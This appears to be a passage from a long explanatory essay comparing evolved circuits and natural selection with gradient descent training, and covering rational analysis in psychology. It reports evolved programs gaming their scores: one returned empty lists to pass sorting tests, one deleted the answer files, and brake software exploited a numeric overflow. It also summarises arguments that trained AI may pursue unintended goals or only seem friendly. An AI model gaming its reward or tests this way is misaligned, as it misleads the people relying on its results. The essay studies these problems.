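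Whitley and colleagues tried this circuit on three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz, a very different frequency from the original chip's. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7°C, it produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed up.

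The researchers had also designed an oscillator by hand, a ring in which each block triggers the next, and loaded it onto four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent, so physical differences between chips affect designed circuits too. But the ring oscillated on every chip, and an engineer who knew the plan could have predicted that it would. The evolved circuit had no plan, and knowing its purpose was not enough to make the same prediction.

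In 2021 the group was still trying to repeat Thompson's tone experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) reported a successful replication, also on an iCE40, using a set-up that could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. The replication makes it unlikely that Thompson's result was a fluke of one chip. Researchers would still have to analyze many such circuits as closely as Thompson analyzed his to learn how often disconnected cells matter.

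### A sorter, a landing aircraft and a broken gripper

The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues includes cases in software, where stray capacitance plays no role. One concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. Its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. In both experiments, people had misjudged what the fitness measure rewarded, as developers still do with some of the rewards they use to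 train AI models.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator reported no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. On a real carrier, the same software would have been disastrous. Rewarding low stress was sensible, and the scoring worked as intended, but the simulator calculated the stress incorrectly.

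In the third case, researchers were evolving ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. For a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm struck the box at just the right angle to force its fingers apart, and the fingers then held the box firmly. The arm did what the researchers had asked for, but they had wrongly assumed that only the motor could open the fingers.

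Different knowledge would have helped in each case. Someone who took the sorting tests literally could have thought of the empty list without knowing how GenProg works. Predicting the aircraft's brakes required knowing how the simulator stored large numbers, and predicting the grip required knowing how stiff the fingers were. The advice to "look at what was actually rewarded" therefore works well for predicting what the sorter did but helps little with the robot arm.

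### How often do such predictions fail?

These stories are selected anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Their request left out cases in which a fitness function worked as expected, so the collection cannot show that design-stance predictions often fail.

Retellings can also exaggerate what happened. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, but Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and made only occasional errors some way outside that range.

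Publication may also hide failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the fitness function and publish only the final, successful experiment. Counting failures in published papers would then underestimate how often they occur, while counting them in the collection would overestimate it. The anecdotes are still enough to refute general claims. For example, a single disconnected cell that affects how an evolved circuit works shows that engineers cannot safely ignore such cells, however rare they are.

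A fair failure rate needs a count of all attempts. Thompson's paper analyses one evolved circuit. *Evolution in Materio*, which describes a tone discriminator evolved in another material, mentions that some attempts failed but does not say how many. *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, by Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, is more informative because it compares how often evolution succeeded for five kinds of logic gate. Bird and Layzell also give a proper count, 10 successes in 20 runs, but with so few runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent. Their figure measures only how often evolution produced an oscillator. It does not distinguish runs that produced nothing useful from runs that produced a radio, and Bird and Layzell do not report how many runs produced radios.

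The predictions would also have to be made before the results are known. Lehman and colleagues warn that outcomes tend to look obvious in hindsight, and ask readers to make allowances for the experimenters. They suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but surprise depends on what a person expected, and anyone who has read about the evolved radio will be harder to surprise. It would be better to have people write down what they expect a circuit to do and whether they base that on the task, the intended role of the parts or physical measurements. Other people would then test every circuit, in conditions fixed beforehand, both inside and outside the range used in evolution. They would have to inspect the high scorers as carefully as the low ones, since a circuit that is really a radio can score well, and it may take an oscilloscope to discover this.

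Finally, the same predictors should be tested on devices that engineers designed by hand for the same tasks. Whitley and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with a ring oscillator. If predictions based on the task failed as often for designed circuits on unfamiliar chips as for evolved ones, the cause would be the new conditions rather than the lack of a designer.

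## Whether gradient descent designs as natural selection does

Thompson's circuit came from a procedure modelled on natural selection. Gradient descent has no population and does not try out random changes, but it also improves a score in small steps and produces mechanisms that nobody planned. If gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection, the parts of a trained network may have free-floating rationales, and we could predict what they do much as a biologist predicts what a kidney does.

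Dennett thought of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a partly evolutionary process. According to *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he held that human culture began through blind variation and selection, and that people gradually took control of it as they came to understand it. In his view, deep learning and genetic algorithms are now making some of culture Darwinian again, because their designs work for reasons no engineer can state precisely. He worried that people might become unable to understand what they had made. Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* presents the same idea with Orgel's Second Rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are", and describes the builders of deep learning systems as "harnessing evolutionary processes to do the heavy lifting".

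Dennett thought that a process could fall between the evolutionary and the intelligent. He adapted a three-dimensional diagram of Godfrey-Smith's to classify cultural changes by how well people understand them, how much the search that produces them depends on chance, and how far someone directs that search. A gradual shift in pronunciation is at one corner and a proof in number theory is at the opposite one. The review adds the example of a company that uses machine learning to look for new uses for cancer drugs and finds that one of the drugs helps prevent dementia. The company directs the search and leaves little to chance, but nobody understands why the drug works. Gradient descent belongs near this example.

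Some people have therefore proposed taking the design stance with the training process, rather than the engineers, as the designer. We would treat an image classifier as designed by training to sort images into categories, just as biologists treat an eye as designed by natural selection for seeing. This is a teleological design stance, since the training process has no beliefs or goals for us to consult.

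### Where the two processes differ

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | A population of differing organisms | Usually a single set of weights |
| **Where changes come from** | Mutation and the mixing of genes, whether or not the results help | A calculation of which way to move each weight |
| **Standard of success** | Survival and reproduction, which depend on surroundings and on other organisms | A formula that usually stays fixed within a stage of training |
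| **Path** | Mostly small changes to what already exists | Small changes to the current weights |
| **Foresight** | None | None beyond the slope at the current weights |
| **Who set the standard** | Nobody | Engineers |

The source of the changes matters most for whether a network's parts have reasons. Nanay describes a dispute about whether natural selection can explain an individual's traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a helpful trait, and she passes it to her daughter. The animal's brother lacks the trait and dies young. Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and that her uncle's death does not. On this view, selection only eliminates individuals. The philosopher Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain an individual's traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Gradient descent avoids this problem because the computer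 uses a network's loss to calculate how to change that same network, so the loss helps explain why the network has the weights it has.

Gradient descent also avoids part of Fodor's objection that natural selection cannot run experiments, because the gradient has a separate entry for each weight. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a slope of zero, so the basic update leaves it unchanged, whereas a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one. But the gradient separates only the effects of different weights. If two features of the input always occur together in training, it contains no information about which one the engineers intended.

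What counts as success in evolution changes partly because organisms affect each other. In Fisher's model, the advantage of having daughters disappears as females become common. When a language model learns to predict text, its loss on a sentence depends on that sentence and its own weights, not on other models. Training is more like evolution in this respect when a game-playing program learns by playing copies of itself, because each improvement also produces a stronger opponent.

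Neither gradient descent nor natural selection brings improvement at every step. The network that had to turn an input of 2 into 6 improved at its first step with a learning rate of 0.05, but a rate of 0.3 would have moved its single weight from 1 to 5.8 and raised the loss from 16 to about 31. The slope was correct at the starting weight, but it would not have held over so long a step.

*Optimisation selective versus predictive*, a forum discussion, suggests viewing gradient descent as a selection among all possible small steps, with the slope of the loss determining which is taken. It notes that gradient descent and natural selection both work locally, with little or no foresight. Neither can deliberately make things worse now to improve them later. Engineers can, like breeders, for instance by starting with easier examples or changing the objective halfway.

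*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training resembles breeding more than natural selection because engineers write the objective, though breeders must wait for useful variants to turn up. Nanay points out that a programmer has a design before the program exists, while natural selection never has one. Engineers who train a network fall in between, since they write the objective but do not design the weights.

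### Price's equation, Lande's equation and the gradient step

Despite these differences, the mathematics of the two processes has a common form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that biologists use to divide up any change in the average of a trait:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each individual, *z̄* is its average and *w* is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how much fitness and the trait rise together. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's, and E is the average over the parents.

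Suppose half the wolves in a population have 60 cm legs and a relative fitness of 0.9, and the other half have 70 cm legs and a relative fitness of 1.1. The average leg length is 65 cm. If cubs have exactly their parents' leg length, the average in the next generation is 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 70 = 65.5 cm. The covariance accounts for the whole increase of 0.5 cm. If every cub's legs instead end up 0.1 cm shorter than its parent's, the last term is −0.1 and the average rises by only 0.4 cm.

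The Price equation holds regardless of why some wolves leave more offspring than others. It is true by definition of any two populations once we match parents with offspring, so no observation could refute it.

The Lande equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande, deals with several traits at once:

Δ**z̄** = **Gβ**

The vector **β**, the selection gradient, gives the slope of relative fitness against each trait when the other traits stay the same. The matrix **G** contains each trait's genetic variance and each pair's genetic covariance. For leg length alone, if cubs fully inherit the differences, the variance is 25 cm² and the slope is 0.02 per centimetre, so their product is again 0.5 cm.

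Suppose that longer legs raise a wolf's fitness by 0.2 per unit of length and that ear length has no effect on fitness. Both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because some genes lengthen both. By the Lande equation, the legs lengthen by 0.2 and the ears by 0.1. There has been selection of both long legs and long ears, but selection for long legs only. A gradient step with the same slopes and a learning rate of 1 would lengthen the legs by 0.2 and leave the ears unchanged.

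Lande's equation, unlike Price's, assumes that offspring inherit differences to the extent recorded in **G**, and that nothing else, such as mutation in one direction, shifts the averages. (Frank writes the equation with the covariances of the traits themselves, which predicts the next generation only if offspring inherit the differences in full.) Predicting many generations ahead also requires assuming that **G** stays roughly the same, although strong selection tends to reduce the variation it acts on.

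To get from populations to a single network, Frank imagines the variants clustering more and more tightly around their average. The slope of fitness across the population then approaches the gradient at one point. The covariance matrix shrinks away, and something else has to determine how far each parameter moves for a given slope. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate does this, and it is the same for every weight. Frank's general formula is

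Δ**θ** = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

where **θ** stands for the traits or weights, **f** for the slopes, **M** for the matrix that rescales them, **b** for other systematic influences and **ξ** for noise. In evolution **M** is the covariance matrix, and in training it depends on the engineers' choice of algorithm. Adam, a popular algorithm, gives each weight its own step size and also lets the weights keep some of the momentum of earlier steps, which counts as part of **b**.

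According to the formula, the two processes differ when a population has no variation in some direction. **M** is then zero in that direction, and selection cannot move the population that way, however steep the slope. For example, selection cannot give pigs wings because pigs do not vary in that direction. Gradient descent can move any weight that has a nonzero slope, although it cannot add a kind of component that the network's architecture lacks.

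Frank calls the formula a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The general form that gradient descent shares with natural selection cannot show that a network's parts have purposes, because it would also fit processes whose products have none.

### When mutation follows the gradient

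Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a narrower result. They consider a simple way of evolving a single network:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.
2. Keep the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, keep the change with probability *e*<sup>−*β*Δ*L*</sup>, and otherwise restore the old weights.
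3. Repeat.

*β* sets how strict the selection is. Mutations go in all directions, but the procedure rejects more of those that raise the loss, so the ones it keeps point downhill on average. For very small mutations, the average change per attempt is −(*βσ*²/2)∇*L*, a gradient step with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. Individual changes vary randomly around this average. With *σ* = 0.01 and *β* = 200, for example, the learning rate is 0.01.

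If the procedure never accepts a mutation that raises the loss, the average change still points down the gradient, but its size no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. Whitelam and colleagues also simulated mutations of ordinary size and found the correspondence in both shallow and deep networks.

The proof applies to any network layout, but it assumes a fixed loss, continuous weights and independent mutations of the same typical size in every weight. The process it describes has no population or sex, and the layout does not change. DNA, by contrast, comes in discrete letters, and some mutations have large effects. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent, and natural selection is more complicated than those methods.

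Even where the proof applies, the two procedures share only their average direction. Both are noisy, but the noise in gradient descent on batches comes from which examples happen to be in each batch, while mutation noise doesn't depend on the examples. This difference can determine what a network does with an input unlike any in its training.

### Two inputs that always agree

A network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show this. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. In training, the two inputs are always equal. When both are 0, the target is 0, which any weights achieve. When both are 1, the target is 1 and the loss is (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss.

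Both weights have the same slope, 2(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 1), so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and the difference *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> never changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, a network that starts at (0, 0) moves to (0.2, 0.2), then to (0.32, 0.32), and approaches (0.5, 0.5). A network that starts at (0.8, −0.4) moves to (0.92, −0.28) and approaches (1.1, −0.1). Training in batches doesn't change this, because the two inputs are equal in every example.

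| Start | End | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.4) | (1.1, −0.1) | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The two networks were trained on the same data with the same objective, and both reached zero loss, but they give different outputs when the inputs disagree. To predict those outputs, we need to know the starting weights and the training method. An architecture and optimiser tend to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and this tendency is called their inductive bias. Here gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting weights.

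Different choices by the engineers would produce different biases. If they had connected only the first input, the output for (1, 0) would be 1. If they had added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the difference between the weights would shrink, and both networks' weights would end up near (0.5, 0.5).

Under mutation and selection, the sum of the weights also settles near 1, because selection acts on it. The difference has no effect on the loss, so independent mutations make it drift, much as a useless trait drifts in a small population. With *σ* = 0.01 and *β* = 200, the difference will typically have moved by about 1.3 after 10,000 attempted mutations, and the output for (1, 0) by about 0.7. Gradient descent preserves the initial difference. The average over many runs of mutation and selection would match that result, but a single network will typically end up far from the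 average.

In both cases, the sum of the weights has a rationale, but the difference between them does not. The weights add up to 1 because that lowers the loss. The second network outputs 1.1 for (1, 0) only because its weights started at (0.8, −0.4), so that output has no purpose, just as the redness of blood has none.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two-input networks differ in what they compute, but networks can also differ in how they compute the same thing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that people evolved on Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures.

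Each Picbreeder network draws one picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and its output is the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does. A user saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents of the next generation. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections. Users had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

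Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without altering its computation. They then gave the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in the skull image. The two skulls look identical, but the researchers also mapped each neuron's activity across all the pixels, and these maps differed greatly between the two networks.

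In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers that Kumar and colleagues describe as patchwork. They call this kind of disorder a "fractured entangled representation" because the network handles one regularity in several separate ways that interfere with one another.

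They also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight moves the mouth up or down, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. We can therefore treat the two networks as the same device when predicting the colour of a pixel, but not when predicting the effect of altering a weight. The same may be true when predicting the effect of further training, which works by altering weights.

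The experiment does not show that selection produces tidy designs and gradient descent untidy ones, because the two procedures differed in several ways at once. The evolved network grew gradually, guided by people who kept changing their minds. The trained network had a fixed layout and a single fixed target, the evolved network's output. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolutionary algorithms with one fixed objective would also tend to produce disorder, and that a more open-ended use of gradient descent might produce less. They analyse three evolved pictures in depth, and their checks make it unlikely that the disorder comes only from the unusual types of neuron or from looking at neurons one at a time.

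Picbreeder also complicates the distinction between represented and free-floating rationales. Users chose the skull because it looked like a skull, so its appearance has a represented rationale. They never saw the neurons, and nobody chose their orderly layout. Earlier research on Picbreeder, which Kumar and colleagues cite, suggests why the layout might have spread. Users get better pictures to choose from when a mutation cleanly alters a whole feature, so they may have unknowingly favoured networks that mutate this way. If so, the layout has a free-floating rationale, even though people did all the selecting.

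Evidence that language models contain the same disorder is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that in three trials of each question, GPT-3, a model from 2020, always added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 instead of 9 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for different objects. But a single mechanism could make the same mistake if animal names disrupted it, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in later models.

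### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Much of the debate about whether training resembles evolution concerns the warning that an AI system trained towards one goal may pursue another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this by pointing out that natural selection favoured human genes only for spreading, yet people use contraception. A related argument is that AI systems will take a "sharp left turn", suddenly becoming much more capable, as humans did once they had culture, and that the methods that kept the systems under control will stop working.

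Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution works on two levels and AI training does not. Natural selection shapes a genome, the genome builds a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain makes over a billion updates in the 20 years of a generation, and nearly everything it has learned is lost when the person dies. Culture let people pass some of this on. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope's explanation for the sudden growth in human abilities therefore does not apply to AI, because developers do not delete billions of steps of learning from a network each time they slightly adjust its design.

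Pope makes a similar objection to the example of contraception. Each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so Pope compares ancestral and modern humans to two separate training runs rather than to one trained system that meets new inputs.

Other critics draw the comparison differently. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* notes that evolution produced the brain's layout and its learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which engineers apply to a layout they have chosen. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* therefore prefers to compare training with learning within a human lifetime, in which the brain's reward system shapes a person's values.

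Pope's point about separate training runs is a good objection to the example of contraception, but it does not apply to the frog. The lead pellet is a new input to a finished mechanism, because the frog already snapped at small dark moving things before anyone flicked the pellet past it, and we can suppose that it did not have to learn the habit.

Pope also concludes that once we know why human abilities grew suddenly, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases, since the mechanism is rarely the same. The objection seems right. A different mechanism can still be evidence if it shares the feature responsible for the outcome, but anyone who relies on it has to say what that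 feature is. For the frog, the feature is that darkness, movement and food occurred together while the habit evolved. The two-input network has the same feature, and we can calculate its result without the comparison to the frog.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the more pessimistic character concedes that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that this affects the lessons he draws. He calls human evolution the only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. The differences don't affect the claim that a perfect training score may not determine behaviour on new inputs, but they matter a great deal to any prediction about which solution training will find.

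Yudkowsky and Soares accept this second point. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, explains that natural selection can store information only in about 3 billion DNA letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so it strongly favours simple solutions. Genes that make people actually friendly may be a simpler way to make them seem friendly than genes that encode a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and can store huge numbers of separate patterns, so they expect it to find different solutions even in the same environment. The argument about friendliness is speculative because, as they admit, biologists have no complete theory of how it evolved. The difference in capacity is real, but we cannot infer how simple a network's solutions are from the size of its memory or from the skull experiment.

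### Which parts of a network have free-floating rationales?

The training objective, the layout of the network and the learning rate all have represented rationales, because engineers chose each for a reason. The data are a mixed case, because engineers had reasons for including a large collection of web pages, but usually nobody had a reason for including a particular sentence.

The weights, and the mechanisms they form, can have free-floating rationales. Suppose training built up a group of weights that tracks whether a name is usually a man's or a woman's, because this helped to predict pronouns. The group is then there for a reason, even if no engineer thought of it. Other features of the weights have no rationale, such as the difference between the two weights in the two-input network. A mechanism may also serve a purpose that someone had in mind. For example, engineers train a chatbot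 to answer questions, though they do not have in mind the arithmetic it uses to recognise a question.

Reproduction matters in natural selection because it allows what a feature achieves to explain why the feature exists. Gradient descent allows this too, even though weights, like pebbles in a sieve, do not reproduce, because a weight's effect on the loss determines its next value. Some of Pope's allies prefer to compare training with learning, which leads to the same conclusion. An animal can acquire a habit because the habit brought it food, without thinking about why.

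When the computer calculates the gradient, it finds that the loss would fall if a certain weight rose slightly. Another objection is that this calculation represents the reason for the change, but it doesn't include why the higher weight helps, for instance that texts about someone called Maria usually continue with "she". Similarly, the cuckoo's nervous system registers an egg against its back, but not that an empty nest means more food.

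A mechanism that could have a rationale may not have one. Researchers can switch off a group of weights and see whether the loss rises, but this reveals only what the group contributes now. To find out why it developed, they can compare copies of the network saved during training, which are a far better record than fossils. They can also rerun training with one thing changed, as Lewens could only imagine doing with the ancestors of polar bears. In the two-input network, adding the example (1, 0) with a target of 1 is enough to give the network's response to that input a reason. The two slopes are then no longer always equal, and both starting points lead to the weights (1, 0).

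## Rational analysis and ideal observers

Dennett defended the assumption of good design as a way of generating hypotheses about animals. Psychologists have since turned it into a method for making numerical predictions. They work out the best solution to a problem a person faces and expect the person to behave accordingly, without first finding out how the person's mind works. The method could also suit trained networks, because engineers set the problem when they choose the training objective and data.

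### Anderson's six steps

The psychologist John Anderson called this method rational analysis. Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), applied it to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. It has six steps:

1. State precisely what the goals of the system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
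4. Derive the behaviour that would best serve the goals, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this behaviour with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the analysis and try again.

In *Is Human Cognition Adaptive?* (1991), Anderson stresses that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment, not from any assumed structure of the mind. The environment in the second step is usually everyday life, which is less orderly than the laboratory. Someone who learns a list of nonsense syllables for an experiment still uses a memory adapted to everyday life.

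Anderson knew of many cases in which evolution does not find the best solution, so he treated optimality as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. This makes it easier to test than Dennett's working assumption. But the sixth step reduces this advantage, because a theorist who can keep revising the assumed goals and environment will eventually find a combination that fits.

### Forgetting and the New York Times

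Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), argue that forgetting, which most people regard as a defect, may be useful in a system with a huge stock of memories, because keeping all of them instantly available would take too many resources. The memories most likely to be needed should be the easiest to retrieve. Let *p* be the probability that a memory is needed now, *G* the gain from retrieving it and *C* the effort of checking it, measured in the same units as *G*. The system should check memories from the highest *p* to the lowest, and stop when *pG* falls below *C*. If *G* is 100 times *C*, it should ignore any memory with less than a 1 per cent chance of being needed.

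To get from this to a forgetting curve, one has to know how *p* changes as time passes since a memory was last useful. Anderson and Schooler could not follow people around and record every demand on their memories, so they used three partial records:

- 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, in which each word requires a reader to recall what it refers to
- recordings of parents' speech, in which each word requires a child to recall its meaning
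- almost five years of Anderson's e-mail, in which each message required him to recall something about the sender

They then asked how the pattern of appearances over 100 days predicted what would appear on day 101. For speech, they counted utterances instead of days. As the time since the last appearance grew, the chance of another fell quickly at first and then more slowly. According to the curve they fitted to the e-mail, someone who had written the day before had about a 25 per cent chance of writing again, compared with about 5 per cent for someone who had last written ten days before.

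In all three records, the odds of another appearance followed a power function of the time *T* since the last one:

odds = *a* × *T*<sup>−*b*</sup>

The exponent *b* was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. On a curve of this kind, every doubling of the delay cuts the odds by the same fraction, about 40 per cent for headlines. None of the three records fitted an exponential curve, such as that of radioactive decay, on which the odds would fall by a constant fraction with every extra day.

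Human forgetting follows a power function too. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler fit his results with the formula 47.56 × *T*<sup>−0.126</sup>, where *T* is in hours. The formula gives savings of about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days.

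Ebbinghaus's exponent is much smaller than the other three, so his memories faded far more slowly than words drop out of the news. Anderson and Schooler did not expect the exponents to match. In their analysis, if the odds of needing a memory follow a power function, so do the odds of recalling it and the time recall takes, though the exponents may differ. The analysis therefore predicts the shape of the forgetting curve but little about its steepness.

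The match in shape would be modest evidence by itself, but the records also reproduce the effects of practice and spacing. A word that had appeared on 52 of the past 100 days, as "Reagan" did in one stretch, had about a 52 per cent chance of appearing the next day. Spacing had been harder for earlier theories of memory to explain. People who study something twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Headlines show the same reversal. A word that appeared twice in one week and then not for two months probably belonged to a story that is now over, whereas a word that appeared twice a month apart may be one the newspaper uses regularly.

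Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has this form because the environment does, although they admit that someone could still call the match a coincidence. They assume only that whatever the brain does gives much the same results as a correct calculation of probabilities, not that it performs the calculation. Psychologists had known the forgetting curve for a century, so the study explained it after the fact. But they counted words in newspapers, and could not adjust those counts to fit the memory experiments.

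Anderson, Schooler and others returned to the subject with much more data in *The Environmental Basis of Memory* (2023). Tweets from popular sources and comments on Reddit had very similar statistics, which agreed with those of the older records. Existing mathematical models of memory predicted the detailed patterns poorly. A new model did better, both on these patterns and on a wide range of memory experiments. The researchers discovered one of its critical variables, the span of time over which an item occurs, only by examining the data. A general idea of what memory is for had been enough to predict the shape of the curve, but predicting the details required a much closer study of the environment.

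### Combining sight and touch

An ideal observer is a model that makes the best possible use of the available information for a given task. Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it, and has to judge its width. Sight gives an estimate of 10 centimetres and touch gives 15. If the person repeated the judgement many times, the estimates from sight would have a variance of 1 (the average squared distance from their mean) and those from touch a variance of 4. Assume that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that no width was more likely than another beforehand. The best estimate then weights each sense by the reciprocal of its variance:

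weight of sight = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

weight of touch = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11

variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The combined estimate is more reliable than sight alone, even though touch is much less reliable than sight. A plain average would give 12.5 with a variance of 1.25, so a person who could only average would do better to ignore touch. Ernst (2006) mentions that having two senses also lets one stand in when the other fails.

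In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Observers judged the height of a horizontal bar about 55 millimetres high. They saw it as a three-dimensional image made of dots, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The experimenters could make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, and could make the bar look taller or shorter than it felt.

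They first tested each sense alone by asking four people which of two bars was taller. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5 per cent of the height. By sight, they could detect about 4 per cent when the image was clear and about 20 per cent when it was noisiest. The variance of each sense's estimates is proportional to the square of its threshold, so these thresholds determine how an ideal observer with the same eyes and hands would weight sight and touch. It would give sight a weight of about 0.82 when the image was clear and about 0.15 when it was noisiest.

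In the main experiment, people used sight and touch together to compare a bar whose visible and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres with another whose heights agreed. The two bars would seem equal when the second matched the first one's visible height if someone relied only on sight, or its felt height if they relied only on touch. The height at which the bars actually seemed equal therefore revealed the weight given to each sense. These weights were close to the predicted ones, as were the smallest differences that people could detect with both senses. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was presented. None of them noticed that the senses disagreed.

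This is a demanding test because the measurements of each sense alone had already fixed the weights, so the experimenters could not adjust them afterwards. The result does not show that anyone's brain calculates a variance, since Ernst and Banks describe how groups of neurons tuned to different heights could produce much the same result by multiplying their responses together. The observers may have had only what Dennett calls competence without comprehension.

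Helbig and Ernst found the same rule in judgements of shape (*Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, 2007). However, the two heights in the original experiment never differed by more than 11 per cent, and people might ignore one sense if the conflict were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the near-optimal results also came from experiments in which people saw and felt the object in the same place. Someone who sees a block on the left and feels one on the right has good reason not to combine the estimates, because there are probably two blocks. An ideal observer in that situation would have to work out whether the two estimates concern the same object, and the simple weighting rule would mispredict that observer's judgements.

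### Can any behaviour look optimal?

The rule for sight and touch assumed that all widths were equally likely beforehand. Most ideal-observer models need a more informative assumption, called a prior, about how probable each possibility was before the evidence came in. Bayesian models use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility is true.

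The prior can make an enormous difference. In an example that Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, use to explain the rule, a blood test is positive for 99.5 per cent of people with lung cancer and for 1 per cent of people without it. If 0.5 per cent of 30-year-old men have the disease, the probability that one with a positive result has it is

(0.005 × 0.995) / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

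For a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior probability of one in three, the same result gives a posterior probability of 0.98. Both conclusions are ideal given their priors. A theorist who sees a doctor reach either one, and doesn't have to measure the prior, can always choose a prior that makes the doctor's conclusion ideal.

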